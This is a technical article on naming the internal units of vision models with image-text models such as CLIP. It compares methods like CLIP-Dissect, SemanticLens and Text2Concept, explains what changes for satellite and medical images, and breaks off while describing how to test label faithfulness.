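# Text-based concept explanations for vision models in specialised image domains without labelled concepts

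## What is explained, and what specialised images change

Text-based concept explanations describe in words what the internal parts of a vision model respond to. An analyst runs the model on a set of unlabelled images and records which ones activate a given part. A second model, trained on images and their captions, then supplies a word or phrase that fits those images. These methods are part of interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

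An analyst might be in charge of a network that sorts satellite tiles (square cut-outs of a larger scene) into land-use classes such as housing, industry and cropland. One of the network's channels gives high values on a few hundred tiles and stays near zero on the rest. She looks at the tiles with the highest values and sees bright rectangles in rows. These could be greenhouses or warehouse roofs, or the channel could respond only to brightness. She has no tiles labelled "greenhouse" to check against, and she cannot alter the network because her agency already relies on its maps. She wants a phrase that describes what the channel responds to, and some evidence that the phrase is correct.

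The network being explained is the *target model*, and its weights stay fixed. A *unit* is any part of it that receives a description. In a convolutional network, the unit is usually a channel, a learned filter that passes over the image and returns a grid of numbers, one for each position. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) follows common usage in calling such a channel a "neuron". It averages the channel's grid into a single number per image, which can serve as the unit's *activation*. The *probe images* are the images on which the analyst records activations. They need no labels, so archived tiles can be used. With N probe images, each unit has a list of N activations.

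A single channel can be a poor unit to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a neuron that fires for objects as unrelated as cellphones and rulers. One common explanation is that networks encode concepts as combinations of neurons, so each neuron takes part in several concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, small network trained to separate them. It takes the target model's activation vector e, computes a much longer vector z = S(We + b), where the function S sets most entries to zero, and reconstructs the original as ê = Vz + c. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the squared error ‖e − ê‖² small while keeping few entries of z active. Each entry of z is an *SAE feature*, which can be described instead of a channel.

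Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre pixel in 64 numbers. Their main SAEs spread those 64 numbers over 1,024 features, of which about 16 are active per pixel. Some 88% of the features matched at most one of 20 groups of mapped concepts such as water or cropland, whereas the median raw dimension matched 12. However, most of the features matched no group, so a feature that fires selectively may still have no known name. An SAE with a frozen, random decoder V was just as selective, but the trained decoder was more accurate, leaving an eighth as much of the variance unexplained.

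### Comparing an image with a phrase

The link to language comes from an *image-text model*. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs. Of the N × N possible pairings, N are real, and training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of those N and lower it for the other N² − N. CLIP was trained with batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step included 32,768 real pairings and more than a billion false ones.

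The similarity is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. After training, it can be computed between any image and any phrase, including phrases that never occurred as captions. A classifier can therefore be built from class names alone. It encodes the names and the image, then chooses the name with the highest cosine similarity to the image. Radford and colleagues tested this method on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and matched the accuracy of an ordinary supervised network without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

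To describe a unit, the analyst passes the probe images through the image encoder and a list of candidate phrases through the text encoder, then looks for the phrase whose similarity to the images rises and falls with the unit's activation. Oikarinen and Weng compare these similarities and activations across the probe images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead gives the unit its own position in CLIP's space, computed from the images that represent it.

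In both methods, the target model never processes the text. The two models share only the probe images, so a phrase can reflect only what the image-text model's encoder detects in those images. If the channel being explained responds to a property that CLIP does not detect, a method that picks the best-scoring phrase will still return one, but that phrase cannot reflect the property.

### The older route through annotated concepts

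Earlier methods got their words from people who had marked concepts in images. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a data set in which most images have pixel-by-pixel masks for objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activation values exceed, enlarged its activation grids to the size of the masks, and kept the regions above the threshold. They compared these regions with the mask of every concept by intersection over union, the shared area divided by the combined area. They counted a unit as a detector of a concept if the score was above 0.04. This cutoff is low, though they report that the ranking of networks stayed stable under other cutoffs.

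Describing single channels makes sense because they carry more nameable content than arbitrary directions do. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to one layer's feature space, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, even though the rotation left the layer's power to discriminate unchanged. But Network Dissection finds only concepts annotated in Broden, so a unit that responds cleanly to anything else gets a poor score.

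Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a concept, such as "striped", and use concept activation vectors to examine how the target model represents it. They collect images that show the concept and random images that do not, record the target model's activations on both, and fit a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The slope of the "zebra" score along that direction measures how strongly the prediction depends on stripes. Some experiments used as few as 30 images per concept, taken from a search engine.

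A search engine can find pictures of striped objects but not Sentinel-2 tiles of salt-damaged soil, and in specialised fields someone with training has to find and mark the examples. *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that reliable satellite annotations often require a visit to the site, so the data sets are small and geographically clustered, and that the large collections cover populated parts of the Global North more densely than the rest of the world. Everyday photographs are better annotated, but even for these, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) lists only a few data sets with concept masks and describes the marking as costly and prone to inconsistency. It uses a segmentation model to draw the masks for any phrase a user types in, so the masks come from another model trained on images and text instead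 of from annotators.

Existing maps can partly replace annotators. In *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes*, Obadic, Levering and colleagues (2024) studied which neighbourhood features drive a model that predicts household income in Paris from aerial images. They took examples of seven concepts from a French land-cover data set, using only patches with more than 90% water for "water". Concepts obtained this way can be no more detailed than the map. Obadic and colleagues also warn that land-cover products contain classes that optical sensors cannot register, and that definitions such as a "high" vegetation index for forest vary between studies.

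### Three meanings of "without retraining"

Text-based methods are appealing largely because they are said to work without retraining, but authors mean at least three things by this. The most common meaning is that the target model stays frozen. A second is that the image-text model stays frozen too, so the analyst uses CLIP as released. The strictest is that nobody fits anything, and the explanation comes from running existing models and doing arithmetic on their outputs.

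Kim and colleagues say their method needs no retraining or modification of the model. This is true of the model being explained, but each concept needs its own fitted classifier, and their significance test typically repeats the fit 500 times. Oikarinen and Weng call CLIP-Dissect training-free, which is strictly true if CLIP is used as released, except that the user chooses a few settings by hand.

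| Step | Target model | Image-text model | What someone fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | frozen | not used | nothing |
| CLIP-Dissect with CLIP as released | frozen | frozen | nothing |
| Concept activation vector | frozen | not used | a linear classifier per concept |
| Training an SAE on the target model's activations | frozen | frozen | the SAE |
| Linear map from the target model's feature space into the image-text space | frozen | frozen | one matrix |
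| Adapting the image-text model to a field | frozen | changed | an encoder, or part of one |

A method that trains an SAE or fits a linear map is therefore no longer training-free, but it still needs no concept annotations and doesn't change a network already in service, so the analyst with the greenhouse channel could use both. Both steps take computing time and add a component that can introduce errors.

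Adapting the image-text model is a larger step, and the word "frozen" can mislead. *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Foundation Models Without Annotations via Ground Remote Alignment* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues, 2023) left CLIP's encoders unchanged but trained a new encoder for satellite images to fit CLIP's embedding space, so the result is a new image-text model.

Some work also does not keep the target model frozen. Obadic and colleagues pretrained their encoder with an extra objective that orders images by income before they tested any concepts. Concepts then aligned with income ranges, which they mostly did not do in a conventionally trained encoder. An analyst cannot use this approach to explain a network that is already trained.

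### What changes in satellite images

Rolf and colleagues argue that satellite data is a distinct modality and that methods built for photographs are poorly suited to it. Most of their reasons also apply to naming units.

The camera points straight down, so a tile has no natural top or bottom. A runway can lie at any angle, and a unit that fires only on north-south runways would need a narrower label than "runway". CLIP's training text comes from the general internet, where people mostly photograph things from the ground.

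Ground resolution, the length on the ground that one pixel covers, limits which labels can be correct. It is 0.3 metres for the WorldView-3 satellite, 10 metres for Europe's Sentinel-2 and 500 metres for the MODIS instrument. Mall and colleagues used tiles of 224 by 224 pixels from Sentinel-2 and from NAIP, an American aerial survey with a resolution of 1 metre. A NAIP tile is 224 metres wide, and a car takes up several pixels. A Sentinel-2 tile is more than 2 kilometres wide, and a car is smaller than one pixel. "Cars" may therefore be the right label for a unit in a NAIP model, but in a Sentinel-2 model it can at best stand for the grey surface of a car park.

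Unlike most photographs, a satellite image tile is not framed around a main subject. At high resolution, it may contain hundreds of small objects, such as houses, trees and vehicles, and a dozen phrases could describe it equally well. Other tiles show only a single land cover. A unit that activates on a tile of unbroken forest could be responding to the canopy texture, the season or the climate zone, since geographic concepts, according to Benson and colleagues, vary in scale from single fields to biomes. Neighbouring places also tend to look alike. If the tiles that activate a unit most strongly all come from one valley, they share its soil, its terrain and perhaps the weather on the day of the overpass, as well as whatever the unit detects.

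Some specialised images also record information that ordinary photographs do not. Sentinel-2 records 13 spectral bands, several of them in the infrared, while CLIP accepts three colour channels. A target model that uses all 13 bands can distinguish two fields that look the same green to a person. Converting the probe images to ordinary colour for CLIP removes that difference, so the best available phrase for both fields will be something like "green field".

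Radar data is even less like a photograph. Sentinel-1 sends out pulses and measures the returning signal in two polarisations, and few captions describe images rendered from these measurements. For some models, the input can't be shown as a single image. Tessera, the second model that Benson and colleagues studied, represents each pixel using a year of optical and radar measurements, so one of its features might track the timing of a harvest. The researchers describe automatic interpretation by language models as not established for Earth observation, and score features against reference maps instead.

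Captions are also scarce. People often write something beside the photographs they post, but satellites produce images automatically, without text. In 2023, Mall and colleagues reported that existing caption sets for satellite images had only around 10,000 examples, compared with CLIP's 400 million, because captions are expensive to write and require expertise. By then, other researchers had begun to filter larger but less uniform sets out of web collections.

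Mall and colleagues trained a satellite image encoder without captions. They paired satellite tiles with geotagged photographs taken on the ground inside them, using 10.2 million pairs at 1 metre resolution and 8.7 million at 10 metres, and trained the encoder to place each tile near CLIP's vectors for its photographs. Text is therefore linked to a tile through what people chose to photograph there, which favours lakes and stadiums over drainage ditches.

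Medical images have the same shortage of concept masks and the same dependence on experts, but captions are easier to get because radiologists write reports on the scans they read. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on the features of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest radiographs and radiology reports. It then had MedGemma, a medical model that accepts images and writes text, name the resulting features. Chest radiographs have a standard pose and a single grey channel, so orientation and scale cause less trouble than in satellite images. However, a finding may occupy a small part of an otherwise normal image. Reports also list what the radiologist looked for and did not find, so the text beside an image can name a disease that the image does not show.

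Suppose a method returns "greenhouses" for the analyst's channel. The label may be wrong, because the channel could respond to any bright roof even if the tiles that activate it most strongly show greenhouses. She can find out only by checking tiles that the label predicts should or should not activate the channel. Even a correct label does not show whether the channel affects the prediction. The channel could fire on every greenhouse in the archive while the later layers give it so little weight that the network would classify the tile as "cropland" with or without it. To test for this, she has to change the channel's activation or trace its contribution to the output.

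## Retrieving words for a unit

The analyst has one activation per tile for her channel. To choose a phrase for the channel, she also needs a score for how well each candidate phrase fits each tile. This score is the cosine similarity between the tile's image vector Iᵢ and the phrase's text vector Tₜ. With both vectors scaled to length 1, it is P(i, t) = Iᵢ · Tₜ. She computes the scores for all N tiles and M phrases once, as an N × M table, and reuses the table for every unit in the network.

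She then has to choose a phrase from this table, and the choice can depend on the rule she uses. Here is an invented example with five tiles and two phrases:

| Tile | Activation | Similarity to "harbour" | Similarity to "water" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: docks with ships | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 2: docks with ships | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3: quay on a wide river | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 4: open lake | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
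| 5: field | 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

One rule averages each phrase's similarity over the three most active tiles, which ranks "water" (0.290) above "harbour" (0.267). Another also subtracts the phrase's average over the remaining two tiles, which ranks "harbour" (0.267 − 0.200 = 0.067) above "water" (0.290 − 0.235 = 0.055). The ranking changes because the lake on tile 4 scores 0.29 for "water" but barely activates the channel. A lead of 0.012 on five tiles is weak evidence, but published procedures differ in much the same way, with thousands of images and up to 20,000 phrases.

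### Working from the most active images

CLIP-Dissect treats the activations as a list q, with one number per probe image, and returns the phrase whose column in P best matches q. Oikarinen and Weng compared several measures of this match on the output units of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. The correct label for an output unit is the name of its class. They used the 1,000 class names as the concept list and ImageNet's validation images as probe images. Cosine similarity between q and each column gave the correct name for 15.9% of the units, while SoftWPMI, the measure they adopted, gave it for 95.0%. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit.

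SoftWPMI is based on *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how probable a phrase is for the unit's most active images with how probable it is in general. The first step is to turn similarities into probabilities. For image i,

p(t | i) = exp(a · P(i, t)) / Σₛ exp(a · P(i, s)),

where the sum runs over every phrase s in the concept list, and the constant a controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best match. Let B be the set of images that represent the unit. The probability p(t | B) that phrase t fits all of them is the product of p(t | i) over the images in B. The score is

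WPMI(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t),

where p(t) is the probability that the phrase fits an arbitrary set of images and λ sets how much this counts. Oikarinen and Weng estimate p(t) by averaging p(t | B) over all units in the same layer. A phrase that fits every unit's images about equally well, as "aerial view" might on satellite tiles, therefore gains nothing from doing so.

In the five-tile example, let a = 10 and λ = 1, and let B contain the three most active tiles. The products are 0.081 for "harbour" and 0.164 for "water", so the first term alone would select "water". Now add a second channel to the layer, which fires on tiles 3, 4 and 5. Its products are 0.050 for "harbour" and 0.226 for "water", which brings the layer averages to 0.066 and 0.195. The first channel's product is 1.23 times the average for "harbour" but only 0.84 times the average for "water", so its label changes to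 "harbour". This change depends entirely on what the second channel responds to, so the same channel could get a different label in a different layer.

The "soft" part accounts for uncertainty about which images belong in B. Each image gets a membership probability mᵢ, and its factor in the product becomes (1 − mᵢ) + mᵢ · p(t | i). Oikarinen and Weng set mᵢ to 0.998 for the most active image, decrease it linearly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to 0 for all others. An image that does not fit the phrase at all therefore multiplies the product by 0.002 if it is the most active and by 0.03 if it is the hundredth. With hard membership, the factor would be close to zero, and one odd image could rule out the right phrase.

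CLIP-Dissect needs only one number per image, so it can label channels, SAE features and the units of *vision transformers*, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It is also fast. Oikarinen and Weng used it to label five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. However, the method does not use the location of a channel's response within the image. If the analyst's channel reacts to a single greenhouse in the corner of a tile, the fields around it influence the label as much as the greenhouse does.

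CLIP-Dissect can also assign a unit a phrase that no probe image shows. Oikarinen and Weng relabelled the output units using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that includes no dogs. CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed for 46 of the 118 dog-breed units, because some of the photographs resemble a given breed slightly more than others do. This could help with objects that are rare in an archive of tiles, but it also means that the label "oil refinery" is no evidence that the archive contains one.

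SemanticLens first reduces the unit to a single vector and only then compares it with text. It takes the most active images, 30 by default, and crops each one to the region that contributed to the activation. To find this region, it uses an attribution method that traces the activation back to the pixels. It then averages the image vectors of the crops:

θ = (1/m) Σ I(cropᵢ), for the m most active images.

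A phrase's score is cos(Tₜ, θ) − cos(T₀, θ), where T₀ is the text vector of an empty prompt. The unit gets the highest-scoring phrase, or no label if that score falls below a threshold.

If the image vectors have length 1, ranking phrases by their cosine similarity to θ gives the same order as ranking them by their average similarity to the images, because the length of θ is the same for every phrase. Without cropping, SemanticLens would therefore choose "water" in the example. Subtracting the empty prompt's similarity, cos(T₀, θ), does not change the order, because it is also the same for every phrase. The subtraction matters when comparing different units or deciding whether the best phrase is good enough.

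Averaging can also mix a unit's concept with whatever tends to appear beside it. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a unit that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat" because cats often sit in them. They model the average as ᾱc + β̄f, where c is the vector of the unit's concept and f is the vector of the concept that appears with it. Averaging over more images of cats in cartons would not reduce β̄. They therefore remove from each image vector what it shares with the vector of a similar image that activates the unit only weakly.

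Because each unit has a vector, the analyst can also search from words to units, for example by encoding "greenhouse" and listing the nearest units in every layer. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes searching an ImageNet classifier for "watermark" and finding units that respond to text printed over photographs.

The same paper compares SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect on 200 units from each of five ImageNet classifiers. A text-to-image model generated 40 pictures for every candidate label. A label's score is the unit's average activation on its pictures, rescaled so that the label with the weakest response gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. With ImageNet's class names as the candidate labels, SemanticLens did better on both ResNets (0.754 against 0.713 on one of them), and CLIP-Dissect did better on the three older VGG networks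 (0.679 against 0.583 on one of them). With the 1,344 labels from Broden, CLIP-Dissect did better on all five. One explanation in the paper is that the most active images of a VGG unit have less in common, which makes their plain average noisy, whereas CLIP-Dissect gives less weight to doubtful images. All five networks were trained on photographs, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better for satellite tiles.

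### Predicting the whole range of activations

CLIP-Dissect uses 100 images per unit and SemanticLens 30. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested how much of a unit's effect on the output such a small set accounts for. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect on the output, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%.

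A label such as "greenhouses" could therefore fit the tiles at the top of the analyst's list but miss most of what her channel does. Oikarinen and Weng found a ResNet-50 channel whose highest activations came from snow and skiing, while its lower ones came from dog-like animals.

Linear Explanations therefore describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts and tries to predict its activation on every probe image:

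q̂ᵢ = Σₜ wₜ · p(t | i), with p(t | i) = σ(a · (Tₜ · Iᵢ + b)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In CLIP-Dissect, the probabilities for one image must add up to 1 across all phrases, so a higher probability for "harbour" leaves less for "water". Here each phrase gets its own probability, so a tile can score high on both. Oikarinen and Weng therefore use SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP but trained with a sigmoid.

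A regression first fits weights that make the squared errors (q̂ᵢ − qᵢ)² small, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A search then builds a short explanation. At each step, it tries the ten highest-weighted phrases not yet chosen and adds the one that improves the prediction most. It stops at ten phrases, or earlier if another phrase would improve the prediction too little. Oikarinen and Weng use 70% of the probe images for fitting, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

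Using the whole range would change the result for the five tiles. Over all five, the activations correlate at 0.77 with the similarities for "harbour" and at 0.69 with those for "water", so a straight-line fit with a single phrase would choose "harbour".

The analyst would have more trouble with the constants a and b. Oikarinen and Weng fit them on ImageNet's validation images, using the class labels and broader categories such as "animal". They treat the constants as properties of the image-text model that hold for any probe images, but this assumption may fail for satellite tiles. If tiles generally have lower similarities to text than photographs do, the sigmoid could return values near zero for every phrase, including the right one. She could recalibrate with labelled tiles, but she turned to text because labels were scarce.

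The weights also need careful reading when words are correlated. If the scores for "harbour", "port" and "marina" rise and fall together across the tiles, the penalty tends to keep one word and drop the others, and a slightly different set of tiles could change which one is kept. Sparse units are also difficult to explain this way. An SAE feature may be zero on almost every image, so a fit that predicts zero nearly everywhere already has a small squared error. Linear Explanations is therefore better suited to channels with graded activations than to features that rarely fire.

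### Mapping the target model's features into the image-text space

In these three procedures, the target model and the image-text model meet only through shared images. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, connect the two vector spaces directly. They pass each image x through both models, which gives the target model's feature vector e(x) and CLIP's image vector I(x). They then look for a matrix M and a vector d that predict the second from the first:

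h(e) = Me + d, chosen to minimise the average of ‖M e(x) + d − I(x)‖² over the images.

This is an *affine map*, a matrix multiplication followed by a constant shift. Fitting it takes one ordinary least-squares regression for each coordinate of CLIP's vector and requires no image labels. Once it is fitted, the analyst can compare h(e) with the text vector of any phrase without further fitting. Moayeri and colleagues rule out more flexible maps because these might change the meaning of the features. A large network could compute "striped" from features that do not represent stripes in any simple way, and the explanation would then describe the map instead of the target model.

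They evaluate the map with two measures. R² is the share of the variation in CLIP's vectors that the map predicts on images left out of the fit. *Retained accuracy* is the accuracy of CLIP's own classifier on the mapped features, divided by its accuracy on CLIP's own image vectors. By both measures, a linear map worked well for models with very different designs. Detecting single concepts is harder. On RIVAL10, a set of photographs with attribute labels such as "wings" and "wheels", the mapped features reached an AUROC of 0.8, meaning that an image with the attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

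As published, Text2Concept mainly describes the features of whole images. It can measure how strongly a tile's features match "harbour", but the analyst wants to know about one channel. To extend the method to single units, she can represent a unit as a direction v in the target model's feature space. Then h(e + v) − h(e) = Mv, because the constant d cancels, and she can compare Mv with text. For channel j in the mapped layer, Mv is column j of M, and for an SAE feature, v is the feature's decoder vector.

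Moayeri and colleagues did something similar with output units. They mapped the class vectors of three ImageNet classifiers into CLIP's space and used a language model to turn them into captions. In a human study, the captions described the right class in more than 92% of cases. Hidden channels are likely to be harder, since no training objective ties them to a nameable class. If two channels nearly always fire together, regression can also divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, so some columns of the map may mean little even if the map as a whole is accurate.

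Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, use the same kind of map but compare concepts in pairs. For a photograph of a truck, they check whether the mapped features are closer to "metallic" than to "ears", so they don't have to decide what counts as a high similarity. They also use the map to locate errors. If CLIP's classifier gives different answers for the mapped features and CLIP's own image vector, they attribute the mistake to the target model's encoder. They acknowledge that this assumes the map is good. An inaccurate map would produce the same disagreement, and they would wrongly attribute the mistake to the encoder.

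### Can the map come from everyday photographs?

Moayeri and colleagues fitted their maps on ImageNet. The analyst cannot do the same for some satellite models, because a network that expects Sentinel-2's 13 spectral bands cannot take a photograph as input.

A network with three colour channels accepts ordinary photographs, but a map M fitted on them may still be poor for specialised images. The less a feature varies in the data, the less precisely regression can estimate its column in M. A feature that separates ploughed from unploughed fields varies a great deal on farmland but may stay almost constant across pictures of dogs and furniture, which would leave its column nearly arbitrary. The image-text model has a similar weakness. If it was trained on web images, it probably gives satellite tiles similar vectors, so an error that is small compared with the distance between a dog and a sofa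 can be larger than the distance between an orchard and a vineyard.

Moayeri and colleagues found that mapped features still classified images well when the images differed from those used to fit the mapping. However, the task was to recognise broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as insects and carnivores, so the result is only weak evidence that the mapping would work on images taken from above.

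The analyst can do better by fitting the map on her own archive of tiles, since the fit needs no labels and these are the kind of images she wants to explain. If the last feature layer has 2,048 features, as in ResNet-50, the regression for each coordinate of CLIP's vector has 2,049 unknowns. With only 1,000 tiles, it could fit the data perfectly without having learned anything useful. To check the map, she should hold out whole regions instead of random tiles, since neighbouring tiles look alike and would make the map seem more accurate than it is.

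In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) applied an affine map to satellite classifiers as part of a method for explaining predictions. They used EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite tiles in ten classes. One of their networks had been pretrained on satellite images and another on ImageNet. Their work shows that the procedure can work on satellite images, though they saw a need for a sanity check on the affine maps.

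Even a perfect map loses distinctions that CLIP does not make. For example, if CLIP gives wheat and barley the same vector, the fit will discard any feature the target model uses to tell them apart.

### Matching decoder vectors with text

When the target model is an image-text model, no map is necessary. For example, the analyst may use a CLIP-like model as her classifier and train an SAE on its image vectors. The SAE reconstructs each vector as ê = Vz + c, so each feature zⱼ contributes a column vⱼ of the decoder matrix V. These columns lie in the space that images share with text, so she can compute the cosine similarity between vⱼ and every phrase's vector and keep the highest-scoring ones.

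Once the SAE is trained, this method needs no images, so there is no need to choose how many active images to use. It suits only features from SAEs trained on the final image vectors, because the image-text model never compares hidden-layer activations with text. For an SAE trained on another network, she would first have to apply an affine map to the decoder vectors, which introduces uncertainties.

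The decoder vector of feature j describes what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The inputs that activate the feature depend on the encoder, z = S(We + b), and in particular on row j of W. Training does not force this row and the decoder vector to point in the same direction, so a label retrieved from the decoder is a hypothesis about when the feature fires, and activations on real tiles can contradict it.

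Renzulli and colleagues considered this procedure for their SAE on chest radiographs but decided against it because they found it difficult to build a reliable medical vocabulary. They did test one of its assumptions, that vectors in MedCLIP's space add meaningfully. They pasted two radiographs into opposite corners of a blank image and tried to reconstruct the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two original vectors. Across 100,000 pairs, the reconstruction had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real vector. The weights averaged 0.49 but varied widely between pairs (standard deviation about 0.3). Radiographs also resemble one another, which makes a high similarity easier to reach. The result supports adding the vectors of whole images, but it doesn't show that individual findings such as "effusion" and "enlarged heart" add in the same way.

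### The gap between image and text vectors

CLIP places images and text in the same space, but image vectors lie in one narrow cone and text vectors in another. Researchers call this separation the *modality gap*. Because of it, a tile of a harbour may be closer to a tile of a desert than to the word "harbour".

To see how this affects retrieval, write each image vector as the average image vector μ plus a remainder xᵢ, and each text vector as the average text vector ν plus a remainder yₜ. The similarity then has four parts:

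Iᵢ · Tₜ = μ · ν + xᵢ · ν + μ · yₜ + xᵢ · yₜ.

The first two parts do not depend on the phrase, so they do not affect which phrase scores highest. The third depends on the phrase but not on the unit, and it raises the score of any phrase that resembles the average image. Only the fourth part relates what is distinctive about this image to what is distinctive about this phrase.

*Mean-centring* subtracts μ from every image vector and ν from every text vector, which leaves only the fourth part. Canizales and colleagues do this before comparing concepts with mapped features. Before training their SAE, Renzulli and colleagues centre MedCLIP's vectors separately for each modality and then rescale them to a standard average length.

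In the five-tile example, centring the image vectors is enough to change the label from "water" to "harbour". The average similarity over all tiles is 0.240 for "harbour" and 0.268 for "water". Subtracting these values from the averages over the three most active tiles leaves 0.027 for "harbour" and 0.022 for "water". Subtracting the averages over the inactive tiles instead gives the same ranking, and this holds for any set of tiles. The mean over all tiles is a weighted average of the active and inactive means, so centring multiplies the difference between those two means by the same factor for every word, here 2/5. The equivalence is exact only if the vectors are not rescaled after centring.

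The choice of average matters in specialised fields. If the analyst subtracts the average of everyday photographs, every tile keeps a large component that amounts to "seen from above", and phrases such as "satellite image" score well for all her units. Subtracting the average of her own tiles removes this shared component. The text average should likewise come from the phrases she is comparing. Centring only gives the image and text vectors the same average, so it does not help if the images spread out along different directions from the text.

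The five procedures make different demands on her:

| Procedure | What must be available | What someone fits | Units it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | activations on probe images | nothing | any unit with one number per image |
| SemanticLens | activations, plus access to the network's internals for cropping | nothing | units whose most active images have something in common |
| Linear Explanations | activations, plus labelled images for calibration | two constants, then up to ten weights per unit | channels with graded activations or several roles |
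| Text2Concept | feature vectors from both models for the same unlabelled images | an affine map | whole-image features, and directions in the mapped layer |
| Decoder matching | an SAE trained on the image-text model's own image vectors | the SAE | features of that SAE |

All except decoder matching use an image-text model that may be separate from the target model, and all five need a concept list.

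### When no phrase fits

Each procedure picks the best phrase on its list, so the channel in the example would get the label "harbour" or "water" even if it responded to sun glint.

This also happens with long lists. Oikarinen and Weng show a first-layer channel in an ImageNet network that CLIP-Dissect labelled "music". People who looked at the channel's images could not find a clear concept either. Another channel responded to white backgrounds, which CLIP-Dissect missed because it is poor at detecting backgrounds.

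A threshold allows a procedure to return no word for a unit, but someone has to choose it. Oikarinen and Weng based theirs on ratings by two evaluators, who looked at the ten images that most activated each of 500 units and scored how well the label matched, from 0 to 1. Units with a SoftWPMI score above 0.16 had an average rating of 0.75, and the rest averaged 0.53. With this cutoff, 78% of the units examined in ResNet-50 counted as interpretable. The SoftWPMI score is therefore informative, but labels below the cutoff were often at least partly right, and some above it were wrong.

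SemanticLens labels a unit only if the best phrase beats the empty prompt by a set margin. Leaving a unit unlabelled can be useful. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes an ImageNet classifier in which several units involved in recognising oxen matched none of the phrases provided. The researchers looked at the images and found that three of these units responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. Forcing one of the phrases onto each unit would have hidden these associations. The required margin varies even within this study, from 0.025 in one analysis to 0.01 in another.

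The analyst can't adopt any of these numbers directly, because scores depend on the image-text model and on how similar the probe images are to one another, and SoftWPMI scores also depend on the length of the concept list. She can set her own threshold by shuffling the channel's activations among the tiles many times and recording the best score any phrase gets each time. A real label should clearly exceed these scores, which show how high the best of many phrases can score by chance.

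This would expose a channel that nothing on the list fits, but not one whose best match is similar but wrong. For example, if a channel responds to greenhouses and "greenhouse" is missing from the list, "warehouse roofs" may score far above chance because both are bright rectangles in rows.

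## Testing a label without labelled concepts

Suppose a procedure labels the analyst's channel "warehouse roofs". The phrase scored higher than every other phrase on the list and clearly higher than the scores from shuffled activations, but both comparisons used the tiles that produced the label. Testing the label requires tiles that were not used to choose it. If the label is right, a person who has never seen the channel's activations should be able to use it to predict which of the new tiles activate the channel. *Label faithfulness* is how well a label supports these predictions.

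An analyst should decide on the test before she labels anything, because several of her choices, including the score, can change the result. If she saw the results first, she could pick whichever score favours the labels she already has. For example, Bouanani and colleagues labelled 200 channels of an ImageNet ResNet-50 with several methods. Their own method beat Linear Explanations by 34.4% to 31.0% on a score that measures how strongly channels respond to generated pictures of their labels. Linear Explanations beat theirs by 24.7% to 21.6% on a score that correlates activations with an image-text model's scores. They attribute the second result to Linear Explanations fitting the whole range of activations, which is close to what the correlation measures.

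The test result can also depend on the threshold above which a tile counts as active. The ResNet-50 channel that fires most for skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals might pass a test of "snow" if only the top 0.1% of images counted as active, but fail if the top 10% did. Before labelling, the analyst should write down the threshold, score, pass mark and control. She should also set aside whole regions for testing, as she would to check an affine map.

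### Predicting which tiles activate a unit

Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, measure faithfulness with *semantic label quality* (SLQ), which they adapted from work on language models. The judge in this test is a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. It receives a label and a set of held-out images and answers 1 or 0 for each, depending on whether it finds the concept there. These answers are the predictions ŷⱼ. The reference yⱼ comes from the unit itself and is 1 if image j activates it above a threshold, which is zero for SAE features. The simplest version of the score is the share of images on which the two agree:

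SLQ-acc = (number of images with ŷⱼ = yⱼ) / N.

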